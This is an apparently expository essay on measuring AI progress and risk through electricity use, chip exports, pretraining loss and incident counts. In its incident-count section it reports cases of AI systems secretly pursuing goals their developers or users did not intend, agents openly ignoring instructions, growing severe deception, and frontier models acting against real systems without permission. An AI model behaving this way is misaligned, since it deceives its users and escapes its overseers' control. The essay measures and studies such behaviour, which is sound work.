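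Total data-centre electricity use also partly tracks how fast utilities and planning offices work, because data centres wait for grid connections, transformers and permits. Some developers avoid the wait by installing gas turbines on site. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas power at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Berkeley Lab's method would still count that electricity, since it starts from the machines, but an indicator based on utilities' sales would miss it. The sites it misses could include some of the most important ones. For example, xAI used gas turbines to help power the Memphis data centre where it trained Grok 4.

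Cryptocurrency mining and ordinary cloud computing can also raise the total without any change in AI. A mining boom would raise EPRI's figure but not Berkeley Lab's. In 2024, 26.7 million of the 30.9 million servers in US data centres were still conventional. An indicator based on data centres' share of national electricity also depends on how much electricity everyone else uses. Berkeley Lab's 2030 percentages rely on a forecast that all other demand will grow by 24% between 2024 and 2030. If electric cars and new factories arrive more slowly than forecast, the data-centre share will rise faster, even with no extra computing.

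### Asking about AI's share directly

The obvious way to avoid dilution is to ask about AI's own electricity use. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from several hundred experts. In the second round, 277 experts estimated what share of US electricity will go to training and deploying AI systems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers of 4% in 2027, 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040. Superforecasters said 3%, 6% and 10%. Describing the result in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that AI "will be responsible for" 7% of US electricity.

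To settle the forecast, someone must decide which electricity use to attribute to AI. This is easier than deciding whether AI caused a death, because it requires accounting rather than a guess about what would have happened otherwise. But it still leaves much room for dispute, because companies also use AI chips for scientific computing and for the algorithms that order social media feeds, while some AI models run on ordinary processors. One forecaster on the panel cited estimates of 11–20% for AI's share of data-centre electricity in 2024, and a calculation of 27.8%.

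In Berkeley Lab's reference case, data centres use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, and AI servers use 55% of that, or 6.5% of the national total. Including cooling and electrical losses in the buildings that house the servers, which add about 14%, raises the figure to 7.4%. The experts' median forecast of 7% would therefore be too high under a rule that counts only the servers, but too low under one that also counts cooling and losses.

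In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* (Reynolds), the superforecaster Dan Mayland describes checking whether a question's starting figure uses the same method as its eventual answer. If the method for estimating AI electricity use changed between the two, the difference could look like several years of growth.

### What electricity tracks well

Electricity use is a reasonable measure of the physical scale of computing, particularly over several years. Berkeley Lab starts from equipment shipments and EPRI from construction projects, and both expect US data-centre electricity use to at least double between 2024 and 2030. If the total stopped growing for several years, and grid delays and efficiency gains could be ruled out as explanations, that would be evidence that the AI build-out had stalled. It would be weaker evidence about whether existing models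 were becoming more dangerous.

Electricity use is also a good indicator of the strain that data centres put on power grids, because that strain depends on their total consumption, regardless of which servers run AI. The indicator works best locally. Data centres use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, so a 20% rise in their consumption there would raise the state's total by about 5%, compared with about 1% for the national total if the same rise happened nationwide.

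Frontier training may also become easier to see in electricity data. EPRI expects the largest runs to need more than 4 GW by 2030. Berkeley Lab's reference case implies that US data centres will draw an average of 74 GW that year, so one such run would account for about 5% of the total while it lasted. The largest runs in 2025 accounted for well under 1%. Spreading a run over several cities, as Google has already done, could hide it in a local utility's figures but would not reduce its share of the national total. Even so, 5% is much smaller than the uncertainty in Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2030.

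## What do chip exports and sales show, and what escapes them?

AI chips have few uses apart from AI, so a count of chips should include less unrelated activity than a count of kilowatt-hours. It should also change earlier, because companies buy chips before they train models on them. A dashboard can use published customs data on the value of goods crossing borders, or researchers' estimates of sales based on chipmakers' accounts.

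### What customs records measure

The international codes that customs services use to classify goods have no heading for AI chips. Heading 8471 covers computers, from laptops to the servers that hold AI chips. Chips can also be shipped as computer parts under heading 8473, or as separate integrated circuits under heading 8542, which includes chips for phones and washing machines. A rise in trade under any of these headings could come from AI or from ordinary electronics.

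The records also give values, but a dollar buys very different amounts of computing power depending on the chip. Epoch AI calculated that in the last quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought 2.33 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on the older H100 and H200, while a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought almost six times as much. A country that switched from H100s to GB300s could import the same value as before and receive more than twice the computing power.

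Re-exports cause double counting. If a server worth $1 million goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to a third country, Taiwan and Malaysia may each record $1 million of exports. Adding their figures gives $2 million for one server, unless statisticians separate out re-exports.

### Two records of the same trade

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Malaysian and Chinese figures for servers sent from Malaysia to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could produce such a gap, because smugglers have reason to hide a shipment's destination from Malaysian officials but less reason to hide its arrival from Chinese officials.

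Some of the $3.2 billion difference could have an innocent explanation. Importing countries usually record where goods originated, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. A server made in Malaysia and sold through a dealer in Hong Kong can therefore count as a Malaysian product in China's figures and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's.

The $3.2 billion difference also doesn't correspond to a definite amount of computing power. If servers cost $40,000 for each H100 inside them, it would buy 80,000 H100s. If the buyers chose GB300s instead and got 2.33 times as much computing power per dollar, it would buy the equivalent of about 186,000 H100s.

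Suppose China's recorded server imports from Malaysia jump next year. The jump could mean that Chinese developers have more AI chips, but several other events would also cause it, and some real increases in computing power would not appear in the import records.

| What happens | Recorded imports from Malaysia | Computing power available to Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers charge more for the same chips | Rise | No change |
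| Companies buy more ordinary servers | Rise | Little change for AI |
| Dealers move a route from Singapore to Malaysia | Rise | No change |
| Buyers order early, before a tariff or control | Rise, then fall | Arrives sooner |
| Smugglers declare servers as something else | No change | Rises |
| Huawei makes more chips in China | No change or fall | Rises |
| Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia | No change | Rises |

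Malaysian customs officers have caught smugglers making false declarations. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), officers seized 72 servers in June, worth about US$13 million, that had been declared as "computer components". Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a similar case in October, in which the servers were declared as electric components. Both shipments were bound for elsewhere in Asia. Together they were worth less than 1% of the $3.2 billion difference.

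Malaysia is only one of the routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the non-profit C4ADS, traces these routes using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. The routes include purchases by universities and a $4.6 billion importer already under US scrutiny. Some evidence comes from outside trade data. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of the restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models.

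### Counting from the seller's side

Epoch AI avoids many of these problems by starting with the companies that sell the chips. For Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates how much of the revenue came from each chip model, then converts the revenue into numbers of chips. To add up different models, Epoch AI expresses them in H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak speed / H100's peak speed).

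Peak speed here means the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Growth estimates can differ greatly depending on whether they count chips or computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, Google's supplier, shipped about 65% more of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster.

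According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence is not statistically significant and that the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not booked any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. A dip in this series could therefore reflect the timing of Nvidia's product releases rather than a slowdown in AI.

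These estimates are closer than customs values to the quantity of interest, but it is harder to settle a question with them because they depend on Epoch AI's assumptions about revenue shares and prices. They also include the many chips that stay in the country where their buyer is based. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

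### How export controls move the figures

Since 2022 the US Department of Commerce has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The rules determine which chips Nvidia may sell, so they change recorded exports whether or not they reduce China's computing power. A fall in exports therefore doesn't by itself show that the policy is working.

After the 2022 controls, Nvidia sold two versions of its chips that complied with the rules, the A800 and H800, which made up about 20% of the relevant revenue until the United States banned them in October 2023. It then introduced a much weaker chip, the H20, which made up about 13% from February 2024 to April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence for it. Legal chip exports to China would have fallen, recovered and fallen again as the rules changed, even if Chinese developers' demand had stayed the same.

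A fall in recorded chip exports to China is weak evidence that controls work, because recorded exports can also fall when dealers send the chips through other countries. Suppose that exports fall in 95% of cases where controls keep chips out of China, and in 90% of cases where dealers reroute most of them. The likelihood ratio in favour of success is then 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.06, so a fall in exports would raise the probability of success from 50% to 51%.

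Controls also give buyers a reason to stockpile. Suppose a company usually imports $100 million of chips a month and expects a ban next month. If it brings forward three months of orders, its recorded imports will be $400 million this month and zero for the next three. The jump could look like a surge in AI development and the drop like a successful ban, even though the company bought the same $400 million of chips over the four months that it would have bought anyway. A tariff announced in advance can have the same effect.

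The difference between Chinese and Malaysian records is a better sign of evasion than direct exports, but a new rule may make it less reliable too. According to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, on 16 November 2026 the United States imposed licensing requirements on semiconductor shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. If the difference shrinks in 2027, smuggling may have fallen, or dealers may have moved to countries the rule doesn't cover.

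### Chips made at home or rented abroad

Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei is keeping its AI chips for the Chinese market. Those chips won't appear in any country's export figures, so researchers have to find them in other ways.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could remove, and therefore how much computing equipment it could power. They excluded one group of buildings because it had too little cooling for AI servers. The remaining four buildings had a combined capacity of 286 MW, and three of them seemed to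 be operating.

To work out which chips were inside, Cottier and Bye looked at what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, so the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

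Leaving out these chips hardly changes a world total, because Huawei makes only about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia (Somala and Bye 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). But it matters a great deal for an estimate of China's capacity. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equal in computing power to about 690,000 H100s. That is roughly four to nine times what $3.2 billion of smuggled servers would provide on the assumptions above.

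Customs records also don't show who uses rented chips. If a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, the records correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia, but not that someone in China is using them. The title of the November rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", refers to this practice. Epoch AI's breakdown by country has the same limitation because it shows only where chips end up.

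China also controls technology exports, and in 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms to its catalogue of restricted exports. Data on trade in goods cover little of the technology these rules affect, because a company can send an algorithm or a model abroad as a file, and foreign customers can use one that stays in China.

### More work from the same chips

Even an exact count of chips would not show how much AI they can run. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared two measures of the world's stock of AI chips over the same year. Peak computing speed grew 2.6-fold, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The two can differ partly because a chip running a large model often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so a new chip with faster memory can do more work even if its peak speed is the same.

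The choice of model makes a larger difference. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running on today's most capable models, or billions running on models that need less compute. Exposure could therefore differ by a factor of ten or more for the same chip count.

### What pretraining loss measures

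Developers can also make models more capable by training them better. One way to observe this is *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. For a test text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token),

where p(correct token) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over the whole text. A lower loss means better predictions. *Perplexity* is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

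OpenAI published its record in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use this measure to compare their progress and inform shared safety standards. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training.

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

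Chip sales show no matching break. The computing power sold each quarter grew about as fast after February 2026 as before, or perhaps a little more slowly. Better training methods could lower the loss without more chips. OpenAI could also have used more of its existing chips for pretraining, which would not affect sales.

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research to computing power it already had. The loss would then have fallen quickly without any sudden speed-up in research. This seems plausible, and it would mean that the chips arrived well before the improvement they made possible.

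The break could also be partly an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that GPT-4 and GPT-4o divide text into tokens differently, which could make their scores hard to compare. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, but the blog's author, Zvi Mowshowitz, doubts this.

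Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

This later stage of training probably contributed to an earlier mismatch between chips and capability. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, although one of its four metrics showed no acceleration. By then, growth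 in the computing power sold each quarter had dropped from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year. A dashboard tracking that growth rate would have shown a slowdown just as capabilities sped up. The chips sold during the 2023 surge may have helped make the 2024 models possible, but a forecaster would have needed to know the length of the delay.

### The case for compute as a proxy

Several researchers still favour computing power, or *compute*, as a proxy for danger. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that compute is measurable, that developers cannot train frontier models without it, and that a limit on it can take effect before a dangerous capability appears. Tests of finished models come later and can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

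Their argument concerns individual training runs and computing clusters more than national totals. Proposals often set a limit of 10²⁵ operations for a run, or 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. A cluster working constantly at that speed would take about 28 hours to reach the limit for a run. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 50 times the limit.

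The largest projects are hard to hide. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading machines have more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. In the Horinger study, outsiders found the site and estimated its size without Huawei's cooperation. Ownership is also concentrated. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a regulator could learn a lot from a few firms.

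But their estimate is too imprecise for a strict threshold. In 8-bit operations, the limit of 10²⁰ per second is the peak speed of about 50,000 H100s. If the Horinger buildings work as one cluster, the central estimate of 81,000 puts them over the limit, but the low end of the range, 36,000, puts them under it.

There is also good evidence that frontier developers need large amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In an invented example, a method makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A developer with few chips would gain little from copying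 such a method.

But the amount of computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, well below the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise this and suggest that experts regularly revise the limit using broad tests of capability, though it would then be only as up to date as those tests. A limit for frontier training also does not cover harm done with small models.

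AI may also be making researchers less dependent on additional compute. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson estimates that the research labour added by AI has already about doubled the pace of progress without running into a compute shortage, though one could still arise later.

Compute gives some early notice, because a developer must have the chips before it can start a large run. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think rival countries can probably see each other's AI projects well currently, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. Chip counts also don't show when a run will succeed. If gw is right about OpenAI, a count of the company's chips would have given up to two years' warning that pretraining loss would fall, but wouldn't have shown when.

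## What does a rising incident count mean?

An incident count is meant to measure the harm AI systems cause, so it should be closer to the target risk than electricity or chips, which are inputs. The best-known counts are rising quickly. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports, increased by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 brought more than all of 2024. Those figures do not show whether AI systems became more dangerous, more widely used or more closely watched.

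### Three factors in one number

A count of incidents is the product of three factors:

recorded incidents = harm per unit of use × amount of use × chance that the database records an incident.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the same factors using epidemiologists' methods for incomplete disease data. Suppose people double their use of an AI system while its makers halve the harm it does per task, and journalists cover such harm twice as thoroughly. The number of reported incidents would roughly double even though total harm stayed the same.

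| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events per million tasks | 10 | 5 |
| Tasks | 10 million | 20 million |
| Harmful events | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that the database records an event | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 20 |

The count has doubled even though the system does half as much harm per task and the same total harm as before. If harm per task had instead doubled in year 2 with use unchanged, and journalists had lost interest so that the chance of an entry fell to 5%, the count would have stayed at 10 while total harm doubled.

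Overall damage from AI depends on the product of the first two factors, so growth in use is part of the answer to whether that damage is rising, but it is a confounder when the question is whether newer systems are safer. A change in the chance of recording distorts both answers.

Separating the first two factors requires a measure of exposure, which few kinds of AI have. Self-driving cars are an exception, because California requires the companies that test them to report their mileage. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the cars drove 23.4 million miles in autonomous mode, and the AI Incident Database recorded 39 self-driving incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly count stayed flat while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They take this to suggest that the growing number of cars on the road, rather than worsening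 safety, accounts for the incidents.

The evidence for the decline is weak, because chance alone could easily produce it (p = 0.274). The mileage also covers only California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

### How entries reach the databases

According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant built most of the original collection from Google searches. The assistant took search terms from an existing set of links and opened the promising results on the first three pages. Because no law required companies to report AI incidents, the collection includes only those that the popular or research press had covered. Today anyone can submit a news report, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident.

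Editors of the AI Incident Database accept alleged harm and near misses, as long as an AI system was "implicated". Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), who work on the database, explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that it isn't always possible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI. A forecaster can settle a question about the database's total without judging any causes, but only because an editor has already made a looser judgement about the AI's role in each entry.

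The number of entries depends partly on how much work the editors can do. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the database's smaller intake of reports in 2022 to limited data collection, not to a fall in incidents. That makes 2022 a poor starting point for a trend, but Booth's growth figures begin there. They include an eightfold rise in reports of malicious AI use, mostly for scams and disinformation. If the database missed a quarter of the reports it would normally have collected in 2022, the true rise was sixfold.

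The count also depends on what the editors choose to look for. In his *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), one of the editors, describes the 148 entries added between May and July 2026. Manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo had led him to search the local press and work backwards through earlier cases, so 14 of the 25 new entries about political influence operations concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. Many of the new entries also describe older incidents. Only about a third of the first 122 give a date within those three months, and one is from January 2020.

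Press attention also affects the count. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. Chen and colleagues found that coverage of robot accidents fell sharply after 2018 as journalists turned to subjects such as predictive policing. In 2025, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination by AI both fell. That could mean there was less harm, or that such stories were no longer news. If a harm becomes so common that newspapers stop covering it, its count will fall even as the harm spreads.

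The OECD monitor is larger and involves less human checking. It draws on a commercial news database, groups articles about the same event, and uses AI to write summaries and explain classifications. By the end of October 2026 it held about 18,700 incidents and hazards (events that could have led to harm), compared with 1,618 incidents in the AI Incident Database at the end of July.

Some of the monitor's entries are not what most people would call AI incidents. One from July 2026 is based on a viral Reddit post claiming that a software company had laid off over 90% of its developers because of an AI system. Another concerns online platforms that failed to use AI tools to detect child sexual abuse.

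*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) uses the monitor's monthly incident counts, which rose from about 20 in 2018 to more than 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. The paper extends the series to 2030 under three scenarios, with results ranging from more than 2,500 incidents a month to fewer than in 2024. It describes the past rise as a "rapid escalation of AI-related risks", but does not adjust the counts for AI use or press coverage.

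The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using the share is a simple way to correct for media attention. If the press publishes three times as many AI stories and twice as many incident stories, the count doubles while the share falls by a third. But the share also falls when newspapers print more about AI companies' profits, so it doesn't measure safety either.

### What counts as one incident

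Both databases merge articles about the same event. In October 2025 the AI Incident Database held about 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents, or 4.4 per incident. Self-driving incidents averaged 7.5 reports each, and incidents involving deepfakes (AI-made images, video or audio of real people) averaged 3.8. A dashboard that counted articles would therefore give a self-driving incident about twice the weight of a deepfake incident.

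Deciding where one event ends and another begins is harder than merging articles. In the batch from summer 2026, a single entry covers the more than 8,000 users Discord wrongly banned. Two delivery robots crashed into bus shelters in Chicago, two days apart, and each crash has its own entry. The crashes therefore added twice as much to the count as the bans did.

Paeth and colleagues discuss a harder case in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The harm lasted for years, and editors could treat it as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. The database lists it as one. Its editors have proposed the term "variant" for a repeat of a known incident with the same causes, similar harm and the same AI system. This keeps the database manageable, but a single failure in a chatbot with millions of users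 could then harm many more people without adding an entry.

There is no standard rule for how incident databases should treat repeated failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the questions that researchers still have to settle. It also points out that databases with different definitions collect different kinds of events. If a database tightened its rules on repeats, its count could fall even if just as many failures occurred.

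### The Loss of Control Observatory's July

The Loss of Control Observatory searches social media instead of relying on press reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The method comes from *Scheming in the wild*, in which Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases of AI systems secretly pursuing goals that their developers or users did not intend.

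They collect posts on X that match search terms for AI and for scheming and contain a screenshot or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. They then screen the posts, score the evidence in each on a nine-point scale, keep those with at least five points, and merge posts about the same incident. The resulting incidents include both scheming and related behaviour, such as an AI agent openly ignoring an instruction.

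Researchers identified 698 incidents in more than 183,000 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9-fold over the period, while the number of posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold. They compare the two because a rise caused only by public interest should have increased both by about the same factor.

The count then nearly doubled in one month. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives 306 incidents for July 2026, 93.67% more than in June, which implies 158 for June. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If incidents occurred independently at a constant rate, the difference between two such months would have a standard deviation of about √(158 + 306) ≈ 22, but the actual difference was 148. Posts are not fully independent, because one popular post can prompt others, but this effect would have to be very strong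 to produce the whole jump.

Growth in use probably explains only a small part of the rise. The Observatory has no figure for how many tasks people gave to AI agents. A rough substitute is Epoch AI's estimate that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, or about 14% a month. If use grew at that rate, recorded incidents per unit of use still rose by about 70% (1.94 / 1.14 = 1.70). Use could have grown faster than capacity in July, for instance if a popular new agent came out.

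The chance that an incident gets recorded may have changed more. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes several incidents that became public within a few weeks, in which frontier models acted against real systems without permission. OpenAI and Hugging Face, Anthropic, and the AI Security Institute had reported them. After such news, a programmer whose AI agent deletes the wrong file may be more likely to post a screenshot and to use a word that the Observatory searches for.

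Atherton's roundup suggests that some of this publicity came near the end of July. If it affected only the last ten days and the first three weeks continued at June's rate, the Observatory would have had to record almost 20 incidents a day, nearly four times the June rate, over the last ten days to reach its July total. Daily counts would show whether that happened. A steady rise from the start of July would count against publicity as the main cause.

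The same correction can be applied to the earlier period, from October to March. At Epoch AI's rate, capacity to run agents would have grown about 1.9-fold. Dividing the 4.9-fold rise in incidents by 1.9 for use and by 1.7 for public discussion leaves a factor of about 1.5. This could be an increase in harm per unit of use, but both corrections are crude, and they may overlap because people who use agents more will discuss them more.

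Some of the Observatory's findings depend less on these corrections. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that most incidents caused no significant harm but a growing proportion involved more severe deception. Growth in use should increase mild and severe incidents alike, so it would not by itself change that proportion. However, people may be more likely to post the alarming cases. The first well-documented example of a behaviour is also informative, regardless of how many people use AI. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found behaviours in everyday use that researchers had previously reported only in experiments.

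The Observatory's announcement also became an entry in another database. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) records the month's more than 300 incidents as one item. A dashboard that displayed both counts would include the same events twice, as 306 incidents and as one.

### Press reports against mandatory collision reports

Self-driving cars allow a more direct test of a press-based count. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, whether or not the press covers it. Abraham and colleagues compared the number of these reports each month with the number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. One of the team, Sean McGregor, wrote the 2021 paper that introduced the database.

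The paper gives the period as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates cover 74 months. Each month, the database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents, and the state recorded between 0 and 22 collisions.

They first calculated the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two series rise and fall together:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x and y are the two monthly counts and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The result was 0.123. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one series that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for, which is 1.5%.

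A reporting delay could hide a stronger relationship, so they also shifted one series by up to six months in each direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the database two months behind the state. This is not statistically significant, and it is close to what random data would produce. With 85 months of data, the highest of 13 independent random correlations, one for each possible shift, would typically be around 0.18.

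Next, they used fixed rules to assign each month to one of six phases modelled on those of an epidemic. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated", and the rules depend on the month's count relative to the average and on the recent trend. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some agreement would occur by chance, so they calculated Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

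κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Much of the disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the first phase, and the state's record was never in that phase. The two could agree in at most the other 39 months. They agreed in 13 of those, or 33%, compared with roughly 21% by chance. This agreement is better than the headline figure suggests but still poor.

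Finally, they looked for changepoints, the dates at which the level of a series shifts. Their algorithm, PELT, divides a series into segments and chooses the division with the lowest total cost:

cost = sum of squared distances from each segment's average + penalty × number of changepoints.

Without the penalty, the algorithm would make every month its own segment. With the same penalty for both series, it found five changepoints in the state's record and three in the database.

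| Collision reports to the state | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | – |
| February 2021 | February 2021 |
| December 2021 | – |
| – | October 2022 |
| August 2023 | – |
| November 2024 | November 2024 |

The most serious failure involves Cruise, which suspended its robotaxis in October 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian. Its collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the average number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The difference is not statistically significant, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to heavy press coverage. A dashboard based on the database would have shown no improvement when hundreds of cars left the road.

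### How fair is the comparison?

The two records count different kinds of events. California's includes every collision by a test vehicle, however minor. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, incidents in other states, crashes of Teslas with a human driver in charge, and a complaint that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. A database of newsworthy events could cover such events well and still correlate poorly with a list of mostly minor collisions.

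The small number of entries also limits how high the correlation could be. Suppose California had about nine collisions a month with a standard deviation of 5.5, which would fit the reported range, and the database contained a random 7% of them. It would then record about 0.6 a month, as it really did, but the expected correlation would be only about 0.45 because chance has a large effect on such small numbers. The actual correlation of 0.123 is well below that, so sparse data explain part of the mismatch but probably not all of it.

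The database's severity ratings were of little help in counting only serious incidents. They come from a field about national security, in which analysts rated 96% of the self-driving incidents as negligible or minor. None has the highest rating, even though some were fatal crashes.

### The case for expert judgement

Abraham and colleagues conclude that an algorithm cannot identify the phase of a risk from press reports alone, but that a panel of experts could. They compare this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments had to declare phases using incomplete case numbers.

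To show how it would work, they reason through the self-driving entries without using the state's data. They leave out Teslas, because a human supervises them, and focus on California, because the entries from elsewhere concern small trials. They then assume that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so the number of incidents depends mainly on the miles driven. From the remaining entries, they pick out three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash that injured several people in June 2022, and the October 2023 incident that took Cruise off the road.

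This is a reasonable account of how the industry developed in California, and it includes the Cruise suspension, which the algorithm missed. But it is a demonstration by people who already knew the history and had seen the collision data. A proper test would give the entries to experts who knew neither the history nor the data, and compare their answers. The June 2022 date is also six months after the nearest changepoint in the state's record.

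The assumption that the cars do not become more dangerous is a greater problem, because experts who make it cannot use incidents to discover that the risk per car has risen. Abraham and colleagues accept that their reasoning identifies changes in how many cars were on the road, not changes in risk per car. The assumption may be reasonable for a car maker with lawyers and a regulator, but it is less reasonable for AI models, whose abilities change with each release.

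### An earlier warning about deepfakes?

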